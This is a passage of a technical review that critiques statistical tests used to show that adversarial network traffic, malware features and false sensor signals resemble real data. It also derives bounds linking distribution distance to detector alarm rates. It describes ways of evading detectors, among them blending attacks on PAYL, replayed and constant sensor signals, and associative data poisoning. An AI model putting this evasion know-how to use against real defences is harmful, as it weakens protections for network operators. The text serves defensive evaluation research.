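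Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an average KS statistic of 0.38 over 78 features of CICIDS2017 and calls the synthetic data "statistically distinguishable" from the original. Every average in Sabeel and colleagues' results is larger. The 2026 paper presents the difference between synthetic and original data as welcome, because its goal is synthetic data that protect privacy and are still useful for training a detector.

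The Hellinger distances look better for Sabeel and colleagues. Slowloris, Slow HTTP test and Hulk average between 0.14 and 0.30 across their variants, which the paper describes as a close resemblance. GoldenEye and DDoS range from 0.31 to 0.52, which it describes as a "medium" resemblance. However, three attacks have Hellinger distances too small to be consistent with their KS statistics. If both measures use the same values, a feature's Hellinger distance must be at least its KS statistic divided by √2. Slowloris has an average KS statistic of 0.52, so its average Hellinger distance should be at least 0.37, but the reported figure is 0.18.

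Binning could explain the discrepancy. If a real feature is always 0 and the generator always produces 0.001, the two cumulative curves are as far apart as they can be and the KS statistic is 1. A Hellinger calculation that puts both values in the same bin gives a distance of 0. Some of the large KS statistics may therefore come from trivial differences between the altered traffic and the real attacks. It is equally possible that wide bins hid differences that matter. Results for each feature, with the bins and sample sizes, would settle the question.

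The experiment does provide some evidence for a narrower claim, that CVAE-AN's samples were closer to the real attacks, feature by feature, than those of three other generative models. Sabeel and colleagues compared the four models on one representative variant of each attack, and CVAE-AN had the highest p-values and the lowest Hellinger distances. They are more cautious in their conclusion than in their results section, and concede that the techniques alone may not guarantee valid samples.

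### Matching features in the wrong combinations

Even if all 100 features had matched, the altered traffic could still be wrong, because tests on one feature at a time compare only marginal distributions.

The smallest example uses two bits. In one data set the bits always agree, so half the records are 00 and half are 11. In another the bits are independent, so 00, 01, 10 and 11 each make up a quarter. Each bit is 1 half the time in both data sets, so testing one bit at a time can't reveal a difference, however large the samples are. But the joint distributions are far apart, with a total variation distance of 0.5, because half the records in the second data set are 01 or 10, which never occur in the first.

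The same thing can happen with network flows. Sabeel and colleagues point out that the average time between packets and the packet rate depend on each other, so it is not feasible to change one without the other. If someone shuffles each column of a table of real attack flows separately, one flow's packet rate ends up beside another's timing. Each column still contains the same values, so every KS statistic is 0 and every p-value is 1, but many rows describe flows that could not exist.

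Correlation similarity is meant to catch this problem, but it still gives a score of 50% when agreeing bits are replaced with independent ones. The documentation for *CorrelationSimilarity*, the measure's implementation in the SDV software library, includes an example in which the real data has a correlation of 0.93 and the synthetic data 0.22, yet the score is 0.64.

The shuffled columns are a useful baseline because shuffling destroys nearly all correlation. Each pair of features then scores about 1 minus half the absolute value of its original correlation. If correlations in the real traffic average 0.4 in absolute value, the shuffled data score 80%, which Sabeel and colleagues treat as a sign of close resemblance. Their scores of 76% to 86% would be easier to interpret alongside the score for shuffled data. SDV's developers warn that two noisy data sets with no trend score highly, and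 recommend leaving out pairs whose real correlation is below 0.4.

Two data sets can get a perfect correlation score and still differ, because the score compares only two features at a time. For example, a data set might have three bits, each equal to 1 half the time. The first two are independent, and the third is 1 only when they differ. Every pair of bits is then independent, so tests on single features and pairs cannot distinguish this data set from one with three independent bits, even though only four of the eight possible combinations occur in it. SDV says that it has no specific similarity measure for trends across three or more columns.

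Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, demonstrated an attack that exploits the gap between marginal and joint distributions. Their target was the training data of image generators, so this is not an attack on an anomaly detector, but the statistics are the same. The attack changes how often two features occur together and leaves the frequency of each one alone. For two yes/no features, the shares of the four possible combinations change as follows:

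| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | a | a + ε |
| Second only | b | b − ε |
| First only | c | c − ε |
| Both features | d | d + ε |

The first feature's frequency is c + d before the attack and (c − ε) + (d + ε) = c + d after it. The second feature's frequency is also unchanged, so no check of single-feature frequencies in the training data can reveal the attack, whatever the sample size.

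Mohus and colleagues trained ten image generators on clean celebrity photographs and ten on an altered set. The photographs were labelled for attributes such as "high cheekbones" and "male". In the generated images, the average correlation between these two attributes rose from −0.135 with clean training data to 0.440 with altered data. Separate tests on the frequency of each attribute did not detect a change (p = 0.307 and 0.910). The effect required heavy alteration, with 58% of the training images replaced for this pair of attributes.

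A broader measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares generated and real images using the internal features of an image-recognition network. It did differ significantly between clean and altered generators in three of the six experiments with pairs of yes/no features. Mohus and colleagues reply that a real victim would probably have no clean generators to compare against.

Their paper also accepts a null hypothesis on weak evidence. In a worked example, the share of generated faces with high cheekbones varied from 5.8% to 50.6% across the twenty generators. A test comparing ten of them with the other ten gave a p-value of 0.315, and they concluded that the null hypothesis "holds". With so much variation and so few generators, the test could have missed a substantial change in frequency. The algebra proves only that the training data keep the same frequencies, not that the generators'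 output does.

### Comparing the bytes of a single packet

A KS test can also give a misleading pass when it is run on the wrong kind of sample. In *Deep PackGen*, Hore, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained software agents to alter malicious packets so that classifiers would label them benign. They removed addresses and port numbers from each packet and represented the rest as 1,525 byte values scaled between 0 and 1, with zeros filling the unused positions. On CICIDS2017, an average of 66.4% of the packets that a classifier had correctly flagged fooled it after alteration. On data from a different network, the figure was 39.8%.

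Hore and colleagues then used a KS test to check whether each successful adversarial packet came from the same distribution as its original. They report the percentage of packets that failed, which they call "out-of-distribution". This percentage requires a separate test result for each packet, so the two samples in each test must be the 1,525 byte values of the original packet and those of its altered version.

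The "distribution" here is the mix of byte values inside one packet, so the test does not compare a collection of altered packets with a collection of real ones. The test assumes that the byte values are independent draws from a common source, but a packet's bytes have fixed roles. One position holds a time-to-live value, which limits how many network hops the packet can make, and others hold checksums or content. The altered packet also shares most of its bytes with the original, so the two samples are not independent of each other.

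The KS statistic ignores the order of the values. Shuffling all 1,525 bytes of a packet would make it useless, but it would still contain the same values. The cumulative curves of the original and shuffled packets would therefore coincide, the statistic would be 0, and the shuffled packet would pass the test.

Small edits cannot fail the test either. With 1,525 values on each side, the critical value is about 0.049. Changing one byte moves the cumulative curve by at most 1/1,525, so an edit must change about 75 bytes before the test can reject. Hore and colleagues describe two successful edits that were too small to fail. One changed the time-to-live value and affected three bytes, which could raise the statistic to 0.002 at most. Another added content in bytes 60 to 100, and those 41 bytes could raise it to 0.027 at most.

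The test therefore mostly measures roughly how many bytes changed, which has little to do with whether the packet still works. A receiver normally discards a packet with a wrong checksum, yet two wrong checksum bytes could change the statistic by only 0.0013. (Hore and colleagues took account of checksums when they altered packets.) A hundred bytes of padding that the receiver ignores could push the statistic over the limit, even though the packet would still work.

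The same arithmetic applies to a proper comparison of collections. Replacing 60 flows with nonsense in one of two identical samples of 1,000 flows raises the KS statistic for any feature to 0.06 at most. This is just below the critical value, so a collection can pass even if 6% of its flows are nonsense.

On average, over 45% of Hore and colleagues' successful packets were out-of-distribution. The share ranged from 0% for some attacks on a decision tree to 92% for web attacks on a support vector machine. Hore and colleagues suggest that the share was higher where attacks succeeded less often, because classifiers that were harder to fool required larger changes. But across the 25 pairings of attack and classifier in their CICIDS2017 results, the success rate and the out-of-distribution share were almost uncorrelated (about 0.04).

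Hore and colleagues called the out-of-distribution packets an "encouraging" result, since packets unlike any known attack could help defenders prepare for new ones. Sabeel and colleagues used the same test, 5% level and reference set (the original attacks), and presented the opposite result as a success. Either aim is defensible, but if researchers can count a rejection as novelty and a non-rejection as realism, they need to say in advance which result would count against the attack.

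### Do tests of the whole distribution agree?

Multivariate tests use all features together, which avoids the problem of checking one feature at a time, but they can still disagree because each is sensitive to different properties of the joint distribution. In *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification*, Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026) applied several of them to the same synthetic network traffic, using a data set of about 170,000 records and 88 features. The tests checked whether the synthetic records matched the real data, as they would for adversarial examples, although these records were not adversarial examples aimed at a detector.

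Zarkadis and Douligeris tried eleven generators and studied four more closely: CTGAN-2, a generative adversarial network; XGB-DF, a diffusion method built on decision trees; DistilGPT2, a small language model; and PATE-CTGAN, a network designed to protect privacy. They used three permutation tests to compare the features' averages, their covariances (how pairs of features vary together) and, using MMD, the whole joint distribution. They also trained two classifiers to tell real records from synthetic ones. The table gives each classifier's ROC-AUC, which is the probability that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of one real and one synthetic record, and is 50% for guessing.

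| Check | CTGAN-2 | XGB-DF | DistilGPT2 | PATE-CTGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averages, p-value | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Equal covariances, p-value | 0.0019 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| MMD, p-value | 0.083 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression, ROC-AUC | 50.9% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 63.2% |
| Random forest, ROC-AUC | 64.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 100% |

PATE-CTGAN is the clearest case. Its data pass the test of averages almost perfectly and pass the covariance test, but the MMD test rejects them, and a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) separates them from real traffic without error. A paper that reported only averages and covariances could have presented this data set as a statistical match.

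For CTGAN-2, the covariance test firmly rejects a match, but the MMD test does not reject one at the 5% level. MMD with a suitable kernel can in principle detect any difference between distributions, including one in covariance, so CTGAN-2 probably passed because the test had limited power. Zarkadis and Douligeris ran the MMD test on random subsets of the data, which would reduce its power.

The other two generators pass all three tests, but the random forest still ranks about 64% of pairs correctly, which is unlikely to be chance with so much data. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, does little better than guessing on the same records. The remaining differences therefore seem to lie in combinations of features that logistic regression cannot use.

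Their MMD p-values of 1.00 are suspicious in another way. In a permutation test, a p-value of 1 means that the real and synthetic samples were at least as close as the two groups in each of the 500 shuffles. Independent samples from the same distribution would rarely be that close. Records copied or nearly copied from the real data could produce such a result, and Zarkadis and Douligeris found signs of overfitting in these generators when they measured the distance between synthetic and real records. The same effect is almost unavoidable when adversarial examples are made by slightly altering real attacks and then compared with the originals. Each altered sample is close to its original, so the two sets look closer than independent samples would.

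Zarkadis and Douligeris interpret their passing test results inconsistently. For the tests of averages and covariances, they say that a high p-value is evidence to reject the alternative hypothesis, which amounts to accepting the null hypothesis. For MMD, they correctly say that they have no evidence to reject the null.

A valid rejection shows that the distributions differ in some respect, even if they pass other tests. The researcher only has to correct for running several tests. For CTGAN-2, the Bonferroni method multiplies the covariance p-value of 0.0019 by three, which gives about 0.006, so the test still rejects.

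## If the distributions match, does the detector respond in the same way?

If altered attacks had exactly the same distribution as the original attacks, a detector would raise alarms on the same share of both. The published tests do not establish an exact match, but the closer the match is, the less the altered attacks can evade the detector. This puts two of the researchers' aims in conflict, because papers that present a match with the original attacks as evidence of realism usually also report that the altered attacks evade the detector.

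### The total variation bound

Let P be the distribution of the original inputs and Q the distribution of the altered ones. A fixed detector divides all possible inputs into those that raise an alarm and those that do not. If A is the set that raises an alarm, the alarm rate is P(A) on the originals and Q(A) on the altered inputs. Since "the input falls in A" is one event, and total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap in probability over all events,

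|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) also interprets total variation as an upper bound on how much an event's probability can differ between two distributions.

Total variation distance also has a second definition, which makes the bound more intuitive. If we pair original inputs with altered ones so that as many pairs as possible are identical, the distance is the share of pairs that differ. The detector gives the same answer to identical inputs, so only the differing pairs can change the alarm rate. If a detector catches 95% of the original attacks and the distance is 0.03, it catches between 92% and 98% of the altered ones. If the distance is 0, it still catches 95%, so the attacker has gained nothing on average.

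The proof requires the detector to stay the same, because retraining it or moving its threshold changes A. P and Q must also describe everything the detector reads. A match between individual packets would not be enough for the intrusion detector Kitsune, which, as Clements and colleagues explain, computes over 100 statistics that describe both a packet and the current state of its channel.

The detector must also judge inputs one at a time. If it examines N inputs together, the distance that matters is between the distributions of whole groups. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) shows that this distance can be up to N times as large when the inputs are independent. A distance of 0.001 per input could grow to nearly 0.1 for groups of 100. If the inputs depend on one another, even an exact match for each input is not enough. An attacker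 could draw one flow from the right distribution and send it 100 times, and a detector that examines the whole group could notice the repetition.

### What successful evasion implies

The bound also works in reverse. If an alteration reduces the alarm rate from 95% to 20%, the total variation distance must be at least 0.75. Grosse and colleagues made this argument informally in 2017, saying that adversarial examples must have a different distribution from legitimate ones because otherwise the classifier would classify them correctly. More precisely, it would misclassify them as often as it misclassifies legitimate examples.

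In *Extending XReason* (2025), a network intrusion classifier labelled 3,058 test records as attacks, then labelled 2,044 of them (66.84%) as normal after they were altered. The total variation distance between the distributions of the 3,058 original records and their altered versions is therefore at least 0.668. The average straight-line distance between an original and its altered version was 1.67, which the paper describes as a small perturbation.

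This is a problem for Sabeel and colleagues' procedure. They wanted their variants to evade a trained detector, and they also concluded that the variants followed the same distribution as the real attacks. Strictly, both can't be true, because if a detector catches most of the real attacks and misses most of the variants, the two distributions are far apart. A test that finds no difference between them has failed to detect it.

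Hore and colleagues' results show the conflict even more clearly. They ran their KS test on packets that had already fooled a classifier. The classifier had flagged every original packet and none of the altered ones, so the total variation distance between the two collections is 1. On average, more than half of the altered packets still passed the KS test.

Using the bound to predict an alarm rate is harder, because researchers can rarely measure total variation across many features. Two finite samples of continuous measurements usually share no values, which makes the total variation distance between the samples 1 even if both come from the same distribution. Sorting values into bins avoids this only when there are few features.

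### Induced false alarms

Attacks that induce false alarms are a useful test of the argument because they start from normal data. If the altered inputs had exactly the same distribution as normal data, they would trigger the detector at its ordinary false-alarm rate. A successful attack triggers it more often, so the two distributions must differ. If the ordinary rate is 5% and the attack triggers the detector 80% of the time, the total variation distance between the distributions is at least 0.75.

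Ahsan and Liu's results fit this prediction. Their four classifiers had correctly labelled every unaltered sensor message of the type they tested, but 80.19% to 100% of the altered messages caused false alarms. The total variation distance between the altered and unaltered messages is therefore at least 0.80, and it is 1 wherever every altered message caused a false alarm. Ahsan and Liu also found that the altered messages had shifted away from benign traffic.

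However, the shift Ahsan and Liu report is too small to explain the rise in the alarm rate. Gibbs and Su give the inequality 2·TV² ≤ KL, where TV is total variation and KL is Kullback-Leibler divergence. The reported KL of 0.62 would limit TV to about 0.56, so the alarm rate could have risen by at most 56 percentage points, but it rose by at least 80. The 0.62 therefore cannot describe the joint distribution of all the classifiers' inputs. It might be an average over separate features or the result of coarse bins.

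Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, altered normal messages on a car's internal network and had much less success triggering false alarms. Across five classifiers and several kinds of traffic, the alarm rate on the altered messages never exceeded 1.8%. The low rate does not show that the altered messages resembled normal ones, because a detector can produce the same output for very different inputs. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm has the same alarm rate on all data.

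### Comparing the detector's scores

A researcher who can run the detector does not need to compare all the features. It is enough to compare the scores. Let F(t) be the share of original inputs that score below t, and G(t) the share of altered inputs that do. If the detector raises an alarm at scores of t or more, the alarm rates are 1 − F(t) and 1 − G(t), so

change in alarm rate = |F(t) − G(t)| ≤ D

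where D is the largest gap between the two curves. This is the KS statistic, computed on the detector's score. It limits the change in alarm rate at every possible threshold, and at some threshold the change reaches D or comes arbitrarily close to it.

The KS statistic works on the detector's scores, though it failed on separate features, because the detector has already reduced all the features and their combinations to one number. In the earlier example, two bits always agree in one data set and are independent in another. A detector that scores 1 when the bits disagree and 0 otherwise would never raise an alarm on the first data set but would raise one half the time on the second. The KS statistic is 0 for each bit and 0.5 for the score, and 0.5 is also the change in the alarm rate.

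The units of the score do not matter either. Gibbs and Su note that any increasing transformation, such as taking logarithms, leaves the KS statistic unchanged.

A researcher who compares samples of scores has to allow for chance. If the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of 10,000 independent original scores and 10,000 independent altered scores is 0.02, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality puts the true gap below 0.05 with at least 95% confidence. At any threshold the operator chooses, the alarm rates for original and altered data would then differ by less than 5 percentage points. The result applies only to the detector that produced the scores.

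### How a small distance can accompany a large change

Suppose a detector raises an alarm at scores of 0.5 or more, and every original attack scores 0.51 while every altered one scores 0.49. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores is 0.02, and MMD with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 is about 0.028. A histogram with one bin from 0.4 to 0.6 shows no difference. But the total variation distance and the KS statistic are both 1, and the alarm rate falls from 100% to 0. Scores of 0.5001 and 0.4999 would cause the same drop in the alarm rate with a Wasserstein distance of only 0.0002.

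This example is artificial, but many attack algorithms look for the smallest change that crosses the threshold, so they tend to produce similar results. In one of Hossain and Moriano's experiments, each byte of a message changed by at most 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The share of malicious messages that a decision tree missed rose from 1.8% to 95.0%, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.93.

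Averaging a distance over many features makes the problem worse. Clements and colleagues tuned one attack on Kitsune's neural network until it succeeded every time while changing an average of 1.01 of the 100 features. A feature's KS statistic cannot exceed the share of inputs in which that feature changed. These shares add up to 1.01, so the average KS statistic is at most 0.0101, however large the changes were. A paper could report this average as an excellent match even though the attack always succeeded.

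**Wasserstein distance** does limit the change in the average score. Suppose the score never changes by more than L times the distance an input moves. L is then called a Lipschitz constant, and

|average score on P − average score on Q| ≤ L · W(P, Q)

This follows because the score divided by L has a slope of at most 1, and Wasserstein distance is a maximum over all such functions. For an autoencoder that scores its own reconstruction error, L can be estimated from the network. If the reconstruction never moves more than K times as far as the input, L is at most (1 + K)/√n for n features. With 100 features and K = 1, L is at most 0.2.

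The bound is useless if L is infinite, as it is for a decision tree whose score jumps at each split, or so large that L · W exceeds the range of scores. Even a small L does not directly limit the change in the alarm rate, because the alarm switches from 0 to 1 at the threshold. In the example with 0.51 and 0.49, L is 1 and the average score changes by only 0.02, as the bound allows.

To bound the drop in the alarm rate, the researcher also needs to know how many original scores lie close to the threshold. An attack that scores at least δ above the threshold can escape only if its score falls by more than δ. If L · W is 0.02, at most a fraction 0.02/δ of the attacks can fall that far. For δ = 0.2, that is 10%, so if 95% of the originals score at least 0.2 above the threshold, the detector still catches at least 85% of the altered attacks.

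Other conditions can also make a small Wasserstein distance informative:

- The original scores are not too concentrated. If their probability density never exceeds C, the KS statistic is at most √(2CW), where W is now the distance between the two sets of scores. *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) discusses this relationship, and *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics* (2022) establishes more general bounds. For original scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.02 limits the change in alarm rate to 20 percentage points.
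- The detector adds smooth random noise to its inputs. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes that Wasserstein distance then bounds the total variation between the noisy distributions. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the limit is about 0.4 · W/σ. With σ = 0.1, the change from 0.51 to 0.49 would reduce the alarm rate by only 8 points, from 54% to 46%. The price is that the detector now misses almost half of the original attacks.
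- The inputs can take only separate values. Gibbs and Su show that if the possible inputs are finite in number and at least d apart, total variation is at most W/d. For a packet count, d is 1, so a distance of 0.02 means that at most 2% of the probability has moved. If the researcher rescales a feature with 65,536 possible values to run from 0 to 1, d is about 0.000015 and the bound is nearly always useless.

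**MMD** has a similar bound. The functions it compares, as Gao and colleagues define it, are those whose norm, a measure of size and roughness set by the kernel, is at most 1. For a score f with norm ‖f‖,

|average of f on P − average of f on Q| ≤ ‖f‖ · MMD(P, Q)

With a Gaussian kernel, only smooth functions have a finite norm. An alarm that switches abruptly from 0 to 1 does not, so the bound does not limit how much the alarm rate can differ between the two distributions. A smooth function that rose from 0 to 1 between 0.49 and 0.51 would need a norm of at least 35 at bandwidth 1. With a norm that large, the bound would allow the average output to change from about 0 to about 1 even at an MMD of 0.028. For most detectors, nobody knows the norm or whether it is finite. Papers also often report the squared MMD, so a reported value of 0.0001 can mean an MMD of 0.01.

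### The same alarm rate on different samples

Even an exact match between distributions preserves only the detector's average alarm rate, not its response to each attack. Suppose a detector catches the first of two attacks and misses the second, and an alteration turns each into an exact copy of the other. The distribution and the alarm rate stay the same, but the detector now misses the altered first attack and catches the altered second. An attacker who cared much more about the first attack would benefit.

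Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*, proved that an adversary can change most of the values in a sample without changing their distribution. The adversary sees a sample from a standard normal distribution and can move each value up or down by a fixed amount or leave it alone. Smirnov constructs a random rule for these moves that produces a new sample with exactly the same distribution. If the fixed amount is one standard deviation, Smirnov's formula implies that on average only about 0.9% of the values have to stay where they were. A detector that flags the highest 5% of values would still flag 5% of values, but often for different members of the sample.

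In *Extending XReason*, 2,044 records changed from attack to normal and 777 changed from normal to attack. Because these changes partly cancelled out, the share of records labelled as attacks fell by only 14.3 percentage points, from 34.5% to 20.2%, even though 31.9% of the 8,853 records changed label.

Studies therefore need to record the detector's answer to each input before and after alteration. Many success rates count only the errors afterwards, so they include inputs that the detector would have got wrong anyway. Hossain and Moriano define success this way. With one of their simpler algorithms, the decision tree missed 273 malicious messages before alteration and 273 after it, which they report as a success rate of 0.018. The net gain was zero. (Their measure of overall performance nevertheless fell from 0.93 to 0.117 in the same experiment. The counts cannot explain such a fall, so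 the figures may come from different sets of messages.)

*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) uses a stricter method. It counts only errors in cases that the system had initially judged correctly and accepted, and separately reports how many occurred without an alarm.

### Malware that stays close to the original

Acharya and Zhang asked whether altered malware could evade a classifier without visibly shifting the classifier's outputs. They used BODMAS, a data set with 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows files, each described by 2,381 features. They had full access to the classifier and changed the feature values directly, without building working files. Some versions of the attack penalized moving too far from the original malware, measured by KL divergence, straight-line distance or MMD.

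Drift was the change in distribution between the malware probabilities that the classifier assigned before and after alteration, so the KS bound applies directly. Success was the share of malware that the classifier labelled benign after alteration, including any it had already missed. The miss rate before alteration must therefore be at least the success rate minus the KS statistic.

In the first experiment, no feature could move by more than 0.0005 standard deviations.

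| Attack | Success rate | KS statistic | Minimum miss rate before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.10% | 0.0183 | 1.27% |
| KL penalty | 3.09% | 0.0159 | 1.50% |
| Straight-line penalty | 3.09% | 0.0121 | 1.88% |
| Straight-line penalty, random start | 3.08% | 0.0038 | 2.70% |
| MMD penalty (linear kernel) | 3.71% | 0.0865 | 0% |

Acharya and Zhang do not report the miss rate before the attack. They give only an overall accuracy of more than 95% on clean files, which allows a miss rate anywhere from 0 to almost 12%. But the fourth row shows that the classifier already missed at least 2.70% of the malware, so at most 0.38 percentage points of the 3.08% can be due to the attack.

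If every row used the same classifier and files, the attack without a penalty added at most 0.40 points. Acharya and Zhang conclude that the KL and straight-line penalties reduced drift without much effect on the attack's success. A simpler explanation is that the attack had almost no success for the penalties to reduce.

They then allowed larger changes and reported an "average" population stability index (PSI) instead of the KS statistic. Each cell gives the success rate, then the PSI.

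| Largest change per feature | No penalty | KL penalty | MMD penalty | Straight-line penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.10%, 0.103 | 2.92%, 0.087 | 3.10%, 0.096 | 2.61%, 0.048 |
| 0.02 | 5.24%, 0.175 | 4.53%, 0.138 | 4.99%, 0.140 | 2.71%, 0.059 |
| 0.05 | 22.37%, 0.328 | 17.69%, 0.245 | 17.43%, 0.223 | 2.85%, 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 72.04%, 0.511 | 52.73%, 0.378 | 58.48%, 0.299 | 3.09%, 0.076 |
| 0.2 | not listed | not listed | 94.91%, 0.333 | 3.51%, 0.090 |

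Within each column, success and drift rise together. The straight-line penalty keeps drift low by preventing nearly all evasion. (Its lowest success rate, 2.61%, is below the minimum miss rate of 2.70% calculated above, so the two experiments may have used different training runs or test files.)

The MMD penalty is less consistent. In the first experiment, it increased the KS statistic from 0.0183 to 0.0865. At a limit of 0.1, however, attacks succeeded more often with the MMD penalty than with the KL penalty, and their stability index was lower. Acharya and Zhang's conclusion that MMD penalties make attacks easier to detect therefore holds only for some of their settings.

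The reported population stability index (PSI) also seems too low for the success rates. If the share of malware with a probability below 0.5 rises from about 3% to 72%, a PSI with just two bins, split at 0.5, is already about 3.0, and subdividing those bins cannot reduce it. The paper reports 0.511 and does not explain what that value averages over. It also reports 0.103 in one experiment and 0.0025 in another, although both have a success rate of 3.10%. The reported index is therefore unlikely to be an ordinary PSI of the classifier's output.

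If the original miss rate was about 3%, the KS bound implies that an attack with 72% success has a KS statistic of at least 0.69 between the classifier's outputs on original and altered malware. Comparing those outputs would reveal the attack.

But a real monitor would usually scan a mixture of files. If altered malware replaced 1% of the files and the rest stayed the same, the KS statistic for the whole mixture could be at most 0.01. A gap that size would be significant at the 5% level only with at least about 37,000 files in each sample.

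## Does resembling normal data mean that an attack will evade detection?

An attack that matches normal data should in principle evade detection, though matching the original attacks doesn't help the attacker. A detector bases its alarm only on the quantities it computes from a packet or a flow. If those quantities have the same joint distribution in attack data as in normal data, the detector flags attacks only at its false positive rate. An approximate match works nearly as well, because the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. With a false positive rate of 1% and a total variation distance of 0.05, the detector catches at most 6% of the attacks.

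This is the best argument for distribution matching, and it is valid. The attack doesn't have to look normal in other respects, because differences that the detector doesn't compute can't affect its alarm. But the researcher has to compare the right quantities with the right reference set, and results in the published experiments depend heavily on both.

### Matching byte frequencies

The idea dates back to at least 2006, when *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* (Fogla, Sharif and colleagues) tested it on an intrusion detector called PAYL. Attackers already evaded detectors that search for known patterns by using polymorphism, which rewrites an attack so that every copy contains different bytes. The copies still did not look like normal traffic, because attack code contains many unprintable characters and normal web requests consist mainly of printable ones.

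PAYL exploits this difference. It measures the share of a packet's content that each byte value makes up, and compares it with that value's average share, f, and standard deviation, σ, in normal packets of the same length. If value i has share pᵢ in a packet, the anomaly score is

score = Σ |pᵢ − fᵢ| / (σᵢ + α)

where α is a constant that prevents division by zero. A second version of PAYL counts pairs of neighbouring bytes instead of single ones.

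Fogla and colleagues collected about 15 days of web traffic to their university department. They trained PAYL on the first 14 days, about 4.4 million packets, and let the simulated attacker learn from the last day. As a baseline they used CLET, a public tool that adds padding to make an attack's byte frequencies more normal but doesn't adapt the bytes of the attack code. PAYL could detect every CLET attack. The researchers' own "blending" attack adjusted the code's bytes as well as the padding, and they spread it over several packets when one packet left too little room for padding.

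For packets of 1,460 bytes, the results were:

| Share of normal packets that raise an alarm | Threshold, single bytes | Packets needed to evade | Threshold, byte pairs | Packets needed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.5 | 3 | 447.7 | 2 |
| 1% | 82.0 | 3 | 531.0 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 239.2 | 1 | 931.9 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 243.4 | 1 | 935.0 | 1 |

The lowest-scoring CLET attacks scored 355 on single bytes and 977 on byte pairs, above every threshold in the table. The blending attack evaded PAYL even at a threshold low enough to flag one in ten normal packets.

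Matching worked because PAYL's score depends only on byte frequencies. The single-byte version ignores byte order, which a program's instructions depend on, so an attack can carry working code in a packet with ordinary frequencies. The version that counts byte pairs records some of the order and gave the blended packets higher scores. But it also gave normal packets higher scores, so its threshold had to be higher, and Fogla and colleagues found it only marginally better at detecting the attack.

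However, the blended packets did not have the distribution of normal packets. PAYL measures distance from an average, so a packet with exactly average frequencies scores zero. Real packets vary around the average and usually score higher. In the hardest setting for single bytes, with packets of 418 bytes and a 10% false positive rate, the attack needed 17 packets, all of which had to pass. Among 17 independently drawn normal packets, at least one would raise an alarm about 83% of the time. The attack evaded PAYL because its packets were closer to the average than many normal packets are.

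Evasion therefore doesn't require a distribution match. Each attack packet only has to score below the threshold, which is possible even if all the packets are alike. Fogla and colleagues point out that an attacker could in theory copy the statistics of a single normal packet, as long as that packet doesn't raise a false alarm. A two-sample test could easily reject a set of packets made this way, although PAYL would pass them all.

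The result also applies only to detectors that use the same quantities as PAYL. Fogla and colleagues note that detectors which look for executable code inside a packet might still catch the attack. They also suggest counting pairs of bytes separated by a gap that the defender chooses at random, so that an attacker who doesn't know the gap won't know which frequencies to match. Their early results were promising, but they left a full analysis to later work.

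### Values, timing and relations between sensors

Industrial control systems make it easier to see which kind of match helps an attack evade detection, because researchers can replace a sensor's readings with a signal that matches normal readings in some ways and not in others. In a water plant, for example, sensors report tank levels and pressures to a central computer, where an anomaly detector checks them. An attacker tampering with the plant may send false readings to hide the effects.

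*No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) distinguishes three properties that such a detector can check. Statistical properties describe a sensor's typical values, such as their average and spread. Temporal consistency means that each reading follows plausibly from earlier ones. Spatial consistency means that readings from different sensors agree, as when a tank's level rises while water flows in.

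They tested four detectors with three kinds of false signal. A replay repeats readings from normal operation. A constant signal holds each sensor at its average. Gaussian noise matches each sensor's average and standard deviation, but each value is independent of the last. The table gives the percentage of readings that each detector flagged. The last four columns cover periods when the plant was under attack.

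| Detector | Normal readings | No false signal | Replay | Constant | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD (one sensor over time) | 9% | 63% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Rule mining (sensors and actuators) | 1.9% | 47% | 1.3% | 0.05% | 49% |
| Autoregression (predicts one sensor) | 0.9% | 28% | 0.5% | 0% | 31% |
| Support vector machine (three sensors, two times) | 4% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The replay column supports the argument for distribution matching. Replayed readings match normal ones in value, timing and relations between sensors, except where the replay starts and stops. All four detectors flagged them no more often than they flagged normal readings.

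The other two signals show that matching normal data more closely on one property can make an attack easier to detect. Noise resembles a sensor's usual values far better than a constant does. For a sensor with continuous readings, a constant signal has a KS statistic of at least 0.5 against normal data, whatever value the attacker chooses. Yet the autoregressive detector flagged 31% of the noisy readings and none of the constant ones. This detector predicts each reading from the previous 20 and checks for a change in its prediction errors, and a constant is easier to predict than independent noise.

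Making the noise less realistic helped it evade this detector. The detector flagged 12% of the noisy readings when the noise had 90% of the correct standard deviation, 5% when it had 80%, and 0.5% when it had half. Ranking these signals only by how well their values matched would have put the most frequently flagged one first.

The other detectors failed in different ways. PASAD compares a stretch of readings with the centre of a cluster learned from normal data, and both the constant signal and the noise landed close to that centre. The rule-mining detector learns rules about which events occur together. A constant signal contains no events, so the rules had nothing to check. Noise triggered some rules because it gave the actuators (pumps and valves) states that contradicted the rules. When Erba and Tippenhauer instead gave the actuators constant or impossible states, detection fell to 5%,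 because no rule covered an impossible state.

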